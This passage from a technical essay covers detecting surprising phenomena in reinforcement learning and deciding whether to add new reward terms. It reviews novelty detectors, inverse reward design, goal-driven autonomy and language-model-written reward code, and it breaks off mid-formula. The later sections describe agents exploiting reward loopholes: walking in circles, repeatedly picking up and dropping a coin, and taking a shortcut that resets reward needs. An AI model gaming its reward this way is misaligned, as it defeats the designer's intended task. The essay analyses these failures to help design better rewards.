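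A weak but persistent surprise calls for a cumulative test. The usual one, CUSUM, keeps a running total:

$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + s_t - k)$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise score at step $t$, and $k$ is an allowance slightly above the normal average. Suppose familiar scores average 1.0, the allowance is 1.2 and the alarm sounds at a total of 6. In familiar surroundings, the total tends to fall back to zero. If a new object raises the average score to 1.5, the total gains 0.3 per step and reaches 6 after 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, even if no single score is remarkable. The designer has to choose both the allowance and the alarm level, and good choices depend on how large the change will be, which nobody knows in advance for an unknown phenomenon.

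### A threshold from the world model

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, try to do without a hand-set threshold. Their agent has a world model that combines a record of the past, $h$, with the current image, $x$, into a compact description of the present, $z$. The researchers also run the model with a blank record, $h_0$. An observation counts as normal if

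$$KL[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h)] \;\le\; KL[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h_0)] - KL[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h_0,x)]$$

KL is the divergence that defines Bayesian surprise. The left side measures how much the image changes the description the model predicted from the past alone. The right side is the threshold, which changes at every step. It measures how much the image helps a model that has no record of the past. With invented numbers, a normal step might have 1 on the left and 10 − 4 = 6 on the right. An unknown object makes the prediction from the past worse and the image harder to interpret, so the left side might rise to 8 while the right side falls to 10 − 7 = 3, which raises an alarm.

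Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the rule on Atari games, grid worlds and simulated robots, and report a false-positive rate of at most 0.01 in every environment. An older method, which applies CUSUM to an ensemble of models, averaged 0.31 on the Atari games and 0.28 on the robots, even though the researchers tuned its settings for each environment. But if these are rates per step, a rate of 0.01 would mean up to 5,000 false alarms in the forager's 500,000 observations.

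The rule was best at detecting obvious changes. When cars in the game Freeway became invisible or changed colour, it detected the change almost at once. When the researchers altered the damping of a four-legged robot, detection took an average of 90 steps for a change in one direction and 113 for a change in the other. The surprise score was higher for altered observations than for normal ones only about 51% of the time, barely better than chance.

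The rule can also flag things that are new only to the agent. In one grid world, the agent always walked through a door from left to right and never learned what the back of the door looked like. When the researchers disabled the goal, the detector flagged the back of the door instead. The detector's accuracy was 0.49, and it rose to 0.91 when the agent had trained from both sides of the door. Zollicoffer and colleagues count this as a distraction from the real change. It need not be a distraction for reward expansion, because a vitamin the agent has just discovered may deserve a reward term even if it has always grown behind the door.

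Even reliable detection of surprise does not determine how an agent should respond. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that uses surprise to decide what a simulated car should ignore. The paper reports that surprise rises with sensor noise. The car drops the sensors that produce the most surprise or, if it has only one sensor, replaces a badly corrupted image with the model's prediction. This preserved driving performance when sensors failed, but a forager with the same safeguard might filter the vitamin out of its observations. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) describes a planner that penalizes actions whose predicted results look unfamiliar, which would steer a forager away from the vitamin.

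### A robot that adds a hidden variable

A detector could also respond only to surprises that affect the agent's performance. De los Riscos and Corbacho (2024), in *Active Causal Structure Learning with Latent Variables*, built a simulated robot on this principle. The robot is 0.75 units wide and heads for a target that it can see through a fence with gaps of 0.5 units. Its causal model comes from a world without fences, so the model predicts that the robot can walk straight to the target. The set-up follows experiments with frogs, which at first bumped into a barrier of sticks in front of their prey and later learned to go round it.

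The robot chooses actions to maximise a utility function, which plays the role of the reward function here. It handles surprise in five steps:

1. Before acting, predict the probabilities of the possible outcomes and the expected utility.
2. After acting, calculate how unusual the outcome was:

$$C = \frac{|-\ln P(o) - H|}{\sqrt{V}}$$

   $H$ is the Shannon surprise that the model expects on average, and $V$ is the variance of that surprise.

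3. Give the score a minus sign if the utility was lower than expected, and convert it into a probability that some unobserved cause is at work. A score of −1 gives 84%, and −2 gives 98%.
4. Test which of the observed variables were themselves surprising. If any were, create a hidden variable and link it to them. If none were, add nothing.
5. At the end of the run, re-estimate the model's probabilities with the hidden variable in place.

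Subtracting $H$ stops the robot from treating ordinary randomness as a discovery. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, heads scores 0.33 and tails scores 3. (For an exactly fair coin, $V$ is zero and the formula breaks down.)

When the robot hit the fence, the most surprising variables were its sense of touch and its distance from the target, which had not shrunk as predicted. The robot created a hidden variable linked to both. When active, this variable raised the predicted chance that a robot touching the fence would still be touching it at the next step from 33% to 70%, and the robot learned to sidestep round the fence. This is a single simulated task, and the robot expanded only its model of the world. Its utility function, which already included a penalty for touching the fence, stayed the same.

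De los Riscos and Corbacho also propose, as work in progress, changing the robot's objective. When the robot detects a hidden cause, its utility function would change to favour situations similar to the surprising one. If those also proved surprising, the robot would add their neighbours to a queue and explore them too. The proposal does not specify when the change would end, but a natural point would be when the queue is empty, which would make the change temporary. The robot would still measure surprise against its original utility function, so the added incentive could not alter the test for further surprises. This is close to reward function expansion, but the new incentive would favour exploring around the phenomenon, much as curiosity does, and would not make the phenomenon itself good or bad.

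For the forager, a trigger based on utility has serious gaps. The robot ignores outcomes that are better than expected, so it would miss a vitamin. Poison removes energy, but the forager's reward function has no term for energy, so the poison would cause no surprise in utility until it led to an early death or a lost birth. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a broader check that raises an alarm when errors in either predicted observations or predicted rewards pass a threshold. The reward errors can reveal that a familiar goal has become harder to reach, but something the reward function leaves out will show up only in the observation errors.

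### Grouping alarms into one phenomenon

A forager that spends two seconds beside a vitamin observes it 100 times, and the resulting alarms should not lead to 100 reward terms. A simple procedure would merge alarms less than a second apart into one encounter, then add that encounter to a group of similar earlier ones, or start a new group if there is no match. The system would consider writing a term only after a group had, say, three encounters.

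This also helps separate surprise from novelty, which Barto and colleagues define as the absence of something from memory. A coin in an odd place is surprising, but the forager already has a group for coins, so it doesn't need a new reward term.

The comparison should account for how each prediction was wrong, because two very different events can produce errors of the same size. Le and colleagues found evidence for this in a grid task where the agent had to pick up a key and open a door. With a curiosity reward based only on the size of the error, one agent scored 1.4 out of 100. The agent's score rose to 91.2 when the memory could compare the full errors. They suggest that picking up the key produced an error about as large as those at ordinary moments, but with a different pattern.

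De los Riscos and Corbacho suggest that two hidden causes are distinct if they disturb different sets of observed variables. That rule would probably treat vitamins and poisons as one cause, because both disturb energy and reproduction. A rule that also used the direction of the error would separate them, since vitamins add energy and poisons remove it. The objects look alike, so the forager has to wait for these effects before it can tell them apart, and an effect on reproduction may not appear until long after the encounter.

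### What surprise misses

Slow changes can escape detection. In Hong's experiments, each robot walked normally for 300 steps before its velocity readings began to drift. Hong tried detectors based on the average, variance and percentiles of the error. All of them almost never detected drift below a certain speed and almost always detected drift slightly above it. A larger world model made smaller errors but did not change that speed, because the detector in that test judged errors relative to their normal variation. Similarly, a food plant that became slightly more toxic each day could harm the forager without being detected.

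Hong's detectors also missed every periodic drift, which Hong attributes to positive and negative deviations cancelling out. That explanation is doubtful, because the error measure squares each deviation, so they cannot cancel. The periodic drifts were also much smaller than the steady drift, which grew to 700 times their peak at the same nominal intensity. The result therefore does not show that periodic changes are undetectable in general.

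Some changes cause harm before a detector can catch them. One of Hong's robots, which hops on a single leg, fell on average 25 steps after a moderate drift began, but the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. This robot was already unstable and fell in about half of the episodes even with almost no drift. Still, a fast-acting poison would also harm the forager before a detector had enough data.

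Finally, a surprise detector misses harm that the model predicts correctly. De los Riscos and Corbacho's robot raises no alarm when an outcome is bad but expected. The forager may find poison surprising the first few times, but its model will soon learn that touching it drains 2 units of energy, and the harm will then continue without surprise. If nobody added a reward term during the early encounters, the detector is unlikely to raise another alarm, and it never raises one for a harm that was present throughout training. A person's corrections can reveal some of these cases, as can differences between sampled answers when the system is a language model.

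## Deciding whether a surprising phenomenon should be rewarded

The coin, the vitamin and the poison all set off the same alarm when the forager sees them. On contact they produce different prediction errors, but the size of the error doesn't indicate whether the object helps or harms the forager. If the forager predicted no change in its stored energy, the stronger vitamin produces an error of 10 units, the stronger poison an error of 2, and the coin almost none. A poison that removed 10 units would be exactly as surprising as the vitamin.

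Keeping the sign of the error helps only a little, because it shows whether energy rose or fell but not whether a rise is good. If touching the object had warmed the ground by 10 degrees, the forager couldn't tell from the plus sign whether to touch another. A detector can therefore identify a change and measure its size, but judging whether the change is good requires a separate standard.

### Means and ends

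The first test is whether the object matters only because it leads to something the existing reward function already rewards. One way to check is to imagine the object without those effects. Nobody would want the forager to collect vitamins that gave no energy and no offspring, so the vitamin is a means, and its results already earn reward.

Ordinary learning can in principle discover that something is valuable as a means. In an experiment from *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016), an agent had to eat to stay alive but did not know at first which of two objects was food and which was poison. It was rewarded only for surviving, with no reward term for either object. An agent that acted at random could not live longer than 25 steps, but the learning agent worked out a survival strategy. However, the researchers tested the agent after every 1,000 training episodes, so it had many lives in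 which to learn, while the forager has only one.

The forager's discounting is a second obstacle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vitamin raises the chance of a birth five seconds later from 10% to 50%. That adds 0.4 expected offspring, worth 0.4 in reward at the time of the birth. Discounted at the Ents' rate of 0.99 per step, it is worth only about 0.03 at pick-up, a tenth of the reward for a unit of food. The forager therefore has an incentive to collect vitamins, but a weak one. A new reward term of 0.4 per vitamin would strengthen it. Raising the discount factor to 0.9999 would also strengthen it, bringing the value at pick-up to 0.39 without a new term.

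A new reward term for the vitamin is therefore a training aid. If it became permanent, the forager would be rewarded twice for the same benefit, once at pick-up and once at the birth. The forager would also keep collecting vitamins after they had stopped working. Bailey's Ents ended up with a permanent reward of this kind for vitamins.

A lasting reward term is justified only where the existing objective is incomplete. Suppose an object leaves the forager unharmed but pollutes a pond from which another colony drinks. The forager's food, offspring and lifespan are unaffected, so its value function will settle near zero for the object. If the forager's designer cares about the pond, the reward function is incomplete, but the forager can't learn this from more experience under the same rewards. The judgment that the object matters has to come from another source.

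### Success measured outside the reward

One candidate is a measure of success that the agent itself never receives as reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the best reward function as the one that leads a particular learning agent to the greatest success by such a measure, which they call fitness:

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[F(h)\big]$$

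Here $A$ is the agent, $r_A$ a candidate reward function, $E$ an environment drawn from those the agent might face, $h$ the agent's life history in that environment, and $F(h)$ the fitness of that history. The obvious candidate is fitness itself. The best reward function by definition does at least as well as this one, and the interesting cases are those where it does better.

In their main experiment, an agent lived in a six-by-six grid with two boxes in randomly chosen corners. A closed box always contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. Fitness was the number of meals. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which assigned different rewards to combinations of hunger and the state of the boxes. In one condition, the agent lived for 20,000 steps, with no food during the first 10,000.

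The best reward functions rewarded eating, as expected, but they also favoured opening boxes. When food was available throughout, the best function gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box and slightly less than zero in every other hungry state. When food was delayed, the hungry agent received −0.01 per step for a half-open box and −0.05 in every other state, so opening boxes was still better. The agent spent the first half of its life playing with the boxes and was ready to eat from them as soon as food appeared. It also learned to run back and forth between the two boxes, whereas under the best function that rewarded only eating, it tended to wait by one box for it to close. Some functions led the agent to keep both boxes open even more often than the best one did, but it then spent too little time eating.

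A second experiment had a more dramatic result. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm, which reappeared in another corridor each time the bird ate it. The bird could see the worm only when standing on it. Singh and colleagues compared a reward for eating alone with a weighted sum of rewards for eating and for actions the bird had not taken recently in the same place.

| Reward | Coefficient for eating | Coefficient for actions not taken recently | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
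|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

When rewarded only for eating, the bird did worse than chance. It planned with a model that kept predicting worms where it had found them before, so it got stuck. The exploration term made it search systematically, although exploring did not directly increase its fitness.

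These results complicate the rule about lasting terms. Opening boxes and exploring corridors are means, but the bird would have gone hungry if the exploration term had faded. Singh and colleagues contrast such terms with shaping rewards, which speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The effect of shaping rewards wears off as the agent learns, so they would not have helped the bird, whose mistaken model made a bad policy look best. On this account, extra reward terms compensate for the agent's limitations and should last as long as those limitations do. That is a reason to keep a vitamin term while the forager is short-sighted, and to remove it if the forager gets a longer horizon or a better model.

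Singh and colleagues also suggest which regularities belong in the reward. The boxes' locations differed between environments but stayed fixed within a life, so the agent could learn them as values. The need to open a box before eating was the same in every environment, so including it in the reward could help. By this standard, one surprising object in one place is weak evidence for a new reward term, because the forager cannot tell whether vitamins are a regular feature of its environments or peculiar to this one.

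Applying the framework directly to the forager would mean running many lives with the vitamin term and many without it, then comparing the results. With 200 sampled environments for each function, the search over box rewards takes 10.8 million simulated lives per condition. A forager could run some of these lives in its world model, but only if the model already predicts what vitamins do. Somebody must also choose the fitness measure. Bailey doubts that anyone could find a single measure for something like an ecosystem, and uses survival as the test instead. Neither approach would work for the polluted pond unless the pond's condition affected fitness or survival.

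### Explaining the event

A forager that can work out why something happened may need far fewer trials. Goal-driven autonomy is a design for planning agents that follows this idea. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, introduced it together with ARTUE, the planning system that forms new goals in response to unexpected events. Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, describe a typical episode, in which a ship carrying cargo runs into a storm. Simplified, it goes like this:

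1. Detect a discrepancy. The planner supplies a route and a list of facts that should hold at each stage. ARTUE removes the expected facts from the observed ones, and "storm signs" is left over.
2. Explain it. ARTUE looks for a cause that fits its knowledge of the world, and concludes that a storm is approaching.
3. Form a goal. A rule written by an expert links this situation to the goal "ship 1 is sheltered".
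4. Rank the goals. Each goal has an intensity, a number for its importance. Shelter outranks delivery, so the planner works out a route to shelter. When the storm has passed, the ship can return to its delivery.

The ranking can use other rules. *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020) mentions one system that gives each goal a priority from zero to ten and another that compares each goal's expected benefit with its cost.

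The forager could handle a vitamin in the same way. When its energy rises by 10 units and it expected no change, the best explanation is that the object stores energy, and a rule about seeking energy produces the goal of finding more. A poison leads to the opposite conclusion, also after a single contact, which is an advantage over comparing whole lifetimes. But a phenomenon's worth is judged at steps 3 and 4, and in ARTUE a person wrote both the rules and the intensities. The explanation only connects an unfamiliar event to something that person already valued, so a forager with no rule about ponds could ignore pollution even after explaining it perfectly.

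Powell and colleagues acknowledge that ARTUE cannot respond to situations its hand-written knowledge doesn't cover. Their extended version, T-ARTUE, asks an expert which goal to pursue and learns from the answers. It reached 90% of the best performance after 5 practice runs in a submarine hunt and 15 in a scenario with a storm and an iceberg. The expert in these tests was a program that always gave the right goal, so the results provide little evidence of how well a busy or uncertain person would do. Without correction after the runs, the system sometimes failed catastrophically, because asking questions could not undo a mistaken early assumption. It could also make the right decision for partly wrong reasons. In one example, it sought shelter because of both the storm and a helicopter's irrelevant position. A forager could likewise credit its extra energy to a red rock that happened to be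 next to the vitamin.

In *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, McKenney and Ruml (2023) object that most of these new goals are unnecessary. Their simulated warship protects cargo ships from hidden submarines. Its one fixed objective is to minimize the total penalty, which is 1 for moving, 20 for a hit on a cargo ship, and 80 for the loss of one. Before each move, the warship samples 30 guesses about where the submarines are, plans five steps ahead in each, and chooses the action with the lowest average penalty. It began to patrol although it had no goal or rule for patrolling. Over 200 random worlds, it incurred lower penalties than ships that followed a fixed patrol or chased the latest attack, and only a planner that could see the submarines did better.

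Patrolling was again a means rather than an end, since it was worth doing only to protect ships already on the list of costs. However, McKenney and Ruml did not run ARTUE, only strategies similar to those its designers had compared it with. Molineaux and colleagues had reported that each of ARTUE's components contributes to its performance. McKenney and Ruml reply that an engine also stops without its carburettor, although other engines run on fuel injection. Their own warship's problem was easier than the forager's in one respect. The number of submarines was unknown, but what a submarine was and roughly how it would behave were known, and the list of costs contained everything that mattered.

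Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, makes a similar distinction. If designers can specify the right goal for every situation an agent might meet, the agent can simply look up its goal. Agents need to reason about their goals when no complete list is possible and the operator is not always available. Underwater vehicles, for instance, can be out of contact for weeks. The same conditions make reward expansion attractive, but they also make it hard to ask a person whether a surprising phenomenon should be rewarded.

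### What the designer meant

If the forager cannot reach the designer, it might still infer what the designer would have wanted. Bailey considered inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an objective from examples of behaviour, but rejected it partly because examples contain no information about situations that have never occurred. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the reward function instead and takes into account what its designer had not considered.

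In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function works well in tests on dirt and grass, but after deployment the robot meets lava. Alice never thought about lava, so the value her function assigns to it is an accident. A reward function with a large penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so the robot should not treat her function as evidence that lava is safe.

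Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this as Bayesian inference over the reward function that Alice really wants:

$$P(\theta \mid \tilde{\theta}, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\,\theta\cdot\tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(\theta)}\;P(\theta)$$

Here $\tilde{\theta}$ is the coefficients Alice wrote, and $\theta$ is a candidate for the coefficients she wants. $\tilde{M}$ is the training environment, and $\tilde{\phi}$ holds the feature totals, such as squares of grass crossed, that a robot following Alice's coefficients collects there. The number $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards, and $P(\theta)$ is the probability of the candidate before the robot considers her choice. The divisor $\tilde{Z}(\theta)$ sums the same exponential over every reward function Alice could have written. The fraction is therefore high when her coefficients lead to behavior that scores higher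 under the candidate than the behavior the alternatives would have produced.

In a small invented example with $\beta = 1$, the training map has two routes of ten squares each, one over dirt and one over grass. Alice can write "prefer dirt" or "prefer grass", and writes "prefer dirt". A square of dirt is worth 0, and the robot considers two possible values for a square of grass (−0.2 and +0.2) and three for a square of lava (−10, 0 and +10). All six combinations start out equally likely.

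- If grass is really worth −0.2, the dirt route scores 0 and the grass route −2. The probability that Alice writes "prefer dirt" is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%.
- If grass is really worth +0.2, the grass route scores +2, and the probability falls to $1/(1+e^{2})$, or 12%.
- Neither route contains lava, so its value drops out of the calculation.

After seeing Alice's choice, the robot is 88% sure that grass is bad. It still assigns a probability of one third to each of the three possible values for lava.

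The average value of lava is $(-10+0+10)/3 = 0$, so a robot that maximises expected reward treats lava like dirt and will cross it to save a little time. Planning with the average ignores the uncertainty that the inference uncovered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the path that does best under the worst of the likely reward functions. In the small case, that robot counts lava as −10 and takes any detour that lowers its reward by less than 10.

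They tested the method on randomly generated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the easier tests, the robot had a separate feature for lava, and its only problem was that Alice's coefficient for that feature was meaningless. In the harder tests, which are closer to the forager's situation, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, none of which was an indicator for lava, and Alice's reward function had been fitted only to examples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot still entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward function literally. Both did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as one of the three familiar terrains, because the classifier could label lava as target.

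An agent can respond sensibly to an unknown phenomenon before anyone has written a feature for it, provided that the phenomenon is distinguishable in the agent's raw observations. But one of the candidate reward functions must be close to the right one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain only as three colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would match what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) partly relaxes this restriction. The designer's written reward is still a weighted sum of features, but the true reward can take any form for which the agent can compute approximate probabilities.

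Worst-case planning also requires choosing a safe outcome to count as zero under every candidate. This choice adds a constant to each candidate's rewards, which changes the worst case but not which outcome is best on average. If the robot's starting position is worth zero, the robot tends to stay there whenever the candidates disagree strongly. A newborn Ent that stayed put would starve in about ten seconds. In preliminary tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting the average outcome of training to zero, so that the robot falls back on what it would have done in training. A forager would then eat familiar plants and leave the new object alone.

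### Caution and the vitamin

Leaving an unfamiliar object alone protects a forager from poison but also makes it miss the vitamin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold" as readily as lava if nobody had mentioned gold. A forager that never touches the object also never learns what it does, so its uncertainty does not fall. The Ents found out about vitamins only because some of them picked one up by chance.

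Boldness is risky for a single agent, which, unlike a population of Ents, may not survive long enough to learn from a mistake about lava. A designer may also care much more about avoiding a disaster than about gaining an unexpected benefit.

Some of this disagreement disappears if the forager can try one object before deciding about the rest. Suppose it finds 20 identical objects that are equally likely to be coins, vitamins or poison, and we count only stored energy, which coins don't change. Avoiding them all leaves its energy unchanged. Taking them all gains 200 units if they are vitamins and loses 40 if they are poison, an average gain of about 53. If the forager takes one and continues only if its energy rises, it still gains 200 from vitamins but loses only 2 to poison, so the average gain rises to 66. Testing one object therefore beats both policies on average, and its worst case is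 only slightly worse than avoiding them all.

That result depends on three conditions. First, the forager must be able to bear the loss. A newborn has 1 unit in store, and an Ent whose store is empty burns its own body mass and eventually dies. Second, the effects must appear soon enough to guide the next choice, which is true of energy but less so of reproduction. Third, the effects must be on something the forager can observe and already values. The object that pollutes the pond would look harmless after one trial because its effects don't meet this condition.

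When trying something is too dangerous, an agent can sometimes investigate from a distance. Dannenhauer and colleagues describe a convoy that meets an unidentified vessel and can either turn back or hold its position and send escorts to identify it. The forager could similarly watch what happens to other creatures that pick the object up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be key to solving the problem, and a person could also teach the agent the missing feature. For lava or the pond, the forager's own experience either comes too late or contains no sign of harm, so the judgment has to come from someone who already knows about the harm.

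## Writing the new term and setting its weight

Suppose someone who knows what the objects do has told the forager's designer that vitamins deserve a reward and polluting the pond deserves a penalty. The detector has supplied only groups of alarms, each with a time, a place and a pattern of prediction errors, so the designer still has to define a feature for each object and choose its coefficient.

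### From an alarm to a feature

To write the feature, the designer must decide what counts as one occurrence, which sensor registers it, and how much time must pass before a repeat counts again. Several features for the vitamin sound alike but reward different behaviour:

| Feature | What the forager could do |
|---|---|
| A vitamin is in view | Stand and look at one, for 50 occurrences a second |
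| The forager is touching a vitamin | Lean against one, also for 50 a second |
| The forager picks up a vitamin | Drop the same one and pick it up again |
| Net change in vitamins held | Hoard vitamins that no longer work |
| Stored energy rises by over 5 units in one step | Seek out anything else that has this effect |

The energy feature measures the vitamin's effect, so the reward stops if vitamins stop working. Ordinary meals should not trigger it, because Ents digest food gradually. But it would miss the weaker vitamin, which adds only 0.5 units.

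Defining even simple events takes many small decisions. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) used four events in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid-world tasks with keys, doors and boxes. A pick-up is any change from carrying nothing to carrying something. A toggle is any change in a door's state or the opening of a box, so closing and reopening a door counts as two toggles. Every drop counts, and a new view is one the agent has not seen before in the same episode (one attempt at the task). Events on an episode's last step count, but a pick-up that completes the task does not earn the pick-up reward. The detector in Metoyer's previous study missed pick-ups and door events on the last step and ignored boxes entirely, so event counts from the two studies are not comparable. The forager's life has no episodes, so "new in this episode" would need a different definition, such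 as "not seen in the last 20 seconds".

Narrower events can work much better. In a task that required the agent to find a key and unlock a door, one reward counted only key pick-ups, the opening of the locked door, and new views. The agent solved the task in all 20 training runs with this reward, but in only 4 of 20 with a reward for all four general events. But Metoyer had tailored the narrower events to this task by hand. The narrower reward was also renewed during an episode in ways the other was not, so the event definitions may not explain the whole gap.

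### The playroom

The playroom, which came up earlier as a precedent for triggers, goes back to an experiment that Singh and colleagues published in 2004. The agent has an eye, a hand and a marker that it can move between objects. It can flick the light switch or kick the ball only when both its eye and its hand are on that object. Each skill it creates for a salient event, such as the light turning on, includes a policy for making the event happen again and a model that predicts when the event will follow. Learning then works like this:

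1. Whenever a salient event $e$ happens, the agent receives an extra reward of

   $$r = \tau\,[1 - P(e \mid s)]$$

$P(e \mid s)$ is the probability the skill's model gave to the event in the previous situation $s$, and $\tau$ is a constant.
2. The agent adds this to any reward from the task and updates the value function that guides its overall behaviour.
3. The agent keeps improving all its skills and models at once, including those it is not currently using.

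If $\tau$ is 1, an event to which the model gave zero probability earns 1, and an event it predicted with 90% probability earns 0.1. The agent therefore turned the light on and off many times, became good at both, and moved on as the reward faded. It kept using the switch because other events required it. For instance, the toy monkey cries out only if the bell rings while the room is dark and music is playing. Producing the cry from scratch takes 14 actions, including turning the light on to find the music block and off again afterwards. When the cry was the only source of task reward, agents with the extra reward learned to produce it much faster than agents without it, on average over 100 repetitions.

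The agent automatically detected the first occurrence of each event, created a skill for it and adjusted the size of the reward. But the programmers had chosen which kinds of event were salient, provided sensors for them, written the formula and set $\tau$. Adding an event only meant putting its name into that formula. If the room had also contained a smell, the agent would have created no skill for it.

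The rewards in the playroom were also temporary, so mistakes did little harm. Barto, Singh and Chentanez write in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills* that such rewards need not identify useful activities infallibly, because the agent will later learn how much each skill is worth. An agent can ignore a useless skill, but a permanent reward term for a useless event gives it a lasting reason to pursue that event.

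### Reward terms written as program code

A language model can write new features instead of filling in a fixed formula. In Eureka (2024), GPT-4 wrote reward functions for simulated robots as program code. The system trained policies on hundreds of candidates and used the results to guide the next batch. According to Metoyer, Eureka's developers reported that its rewards outperformed expert-written ones on most of their tasks. Auto MC-Reward (2024) applied automated reward design to Minecraft. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) notes that such rewards typically train smaller agents, not the language model that wrote them.

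More recent systems edit individual parts of a reward function. *RF-Agent* (2026) records the value of each component during training and prompts a language model to combine the best components of several functions. *MLREF* (2026) keeps a pool of reusable components and can undo a merge. On 17 tasks, it improved on earlier language-model methods by an average of 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation. *Reward Engine* (2026) links each written criterion to a check that a computer can run. It then tests its own reward adversarially, repairs the weaknesses it finds, and numbers each version.

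Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, treat reward design as debugging. Their system works in five steps:

1. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads a description of the task and writes a Python function that supplies extra rewards. The function can read the agent's position, what it is carrying and short descriptions of events.
2. An agent trains on this reward for 500 episodes.
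3. A program compares reward with success. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, it warns that the agent may be collecting extra rewards without completing the task. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the extra rewards may be too weak.
4. The language model receives its old code, the results and the warnings, and writes a new version. Steps 2 to 4 can repeat up to three times.
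5. A new agent trains from scratch on the final version for 3,000 episodes.

The success rates below are averages over ten runs. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

| Task | No extra reward | First version | Revised version | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
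| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

In LavaGap, where the agent must cross a room without stepping in lava, the extra rewards did more harm than good. The warnings may also account for less of the gains on the other two tasks than the table suggests, because the revision prompts included a general list of common mistakes that the prompt for the first version lacked. On DoorKey, revision reached 87.6% with this list but no warnings about the particular run, compared with 68.6% with neither.

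In a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the model writing the first version the same list and a complete task description. Revision then raised Haiku's success on DoorKey from 79.2% to 94.6%, but none of the six differences across three language models and two tasks, including this one, was statistically significant. A simpler procedure that wrote two functions, revised them using only the numerical results and kept the best one reached 98.4%. Much of the benefit seems to come from telling the model in advance what usually goes wrong and from trying several versions.

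The procedure depends on a success rate that the reward function cannot alter. When Wang and colleagues applied it to simulated running robots, which have no yes-or-no criterion of success, the program recorded every attempt as a failure. It then issued a false warning in every round, and the language model removed reward terms that had been working. For the forager, a language model could easily write a vitamin term, but nobody has defined success with vitamins, so the model would have no independent result to debug the term against.

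### How the form of a term creates loopholes

One reward function in Wang and colleagues' study gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. One hundred forward steps would therefore earn 2, while MiniGrid's own reward for completing a task is at most 1. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time.

A coin term can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the forager earns 0.3 for each pick-up, and a pick-up and a drop each take one step of 0.02 seconds. By repeatedly picking up and dropping a single coin, it can complete 25 cycles a second and earn 25 × 0.3 = 7.5 per second. If food earns 0.3 per unit, the forager would have to eat 25 units a second to earn as much.

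With Bailey's net-change term, each drop cancels the 0.3 from the pick-up, so the cycle earns no net reward. Because later rewards count for slightly less, repeating the cycle forever is still worth about 0.15, but keeping the coin is worth 0.3. The same formula prevents two Ents from increasing their combined reward by passing a coin back and forth, since whatever one gains the other loses.

However, it does not do this for every currency. Two of the four currencies in Bailey's simulation represent services and skills, and an Ent that gives one of these away keeps its own supply. Two Ents could therefore keep giving to each other, and both would see their totals rise and earn 0.1 per unit received. Bailey saw no major trends in such transfers, so the Ents apparently did not exploit this on a large scale. Whether a net-change term is safe depends on whether the environment conserves the quantity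 it measures.

Another approach is to limit how much an event can earn. Metoyer gave the agent a "need" between 0 and 1 for each of the four events, starting at 0.5. An event reduces its need, and the reward is the resulting fall in a weighted sum of the squared needs:

$$r_t = \sum_k w_k h_{k,t}^2 - \sum_k w_k h_{k,t+1}^2$$

Here $h_{k,t}$ is need $k$ at step $t$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Once the pick-up need reaches zero, further pick-ups give no reward until it refills. In the reward Metoyer selected, only the need for new views refilled, and the total reward from all four events could not exceed about 0.64 per episode.

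Even with that limit, the reward can ruin learning if the agent finds an easy source of it first. Metoyer retrained the agent in a version of DoorKey where an otherwise useless action reset every need to zero, so the agent could collect the remaining reward at once. Its average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, which was lower than with no extra reward. In Metoyer's previous study, agents with a similar shortcut stopped solving the task even though solving it would have earned more.

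### Terms that leave the goal unchanged

Designers can add one kind of term without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, call it potential-based shaping. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state $s$. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

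where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, 0.99 per step for the Ents. Over $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

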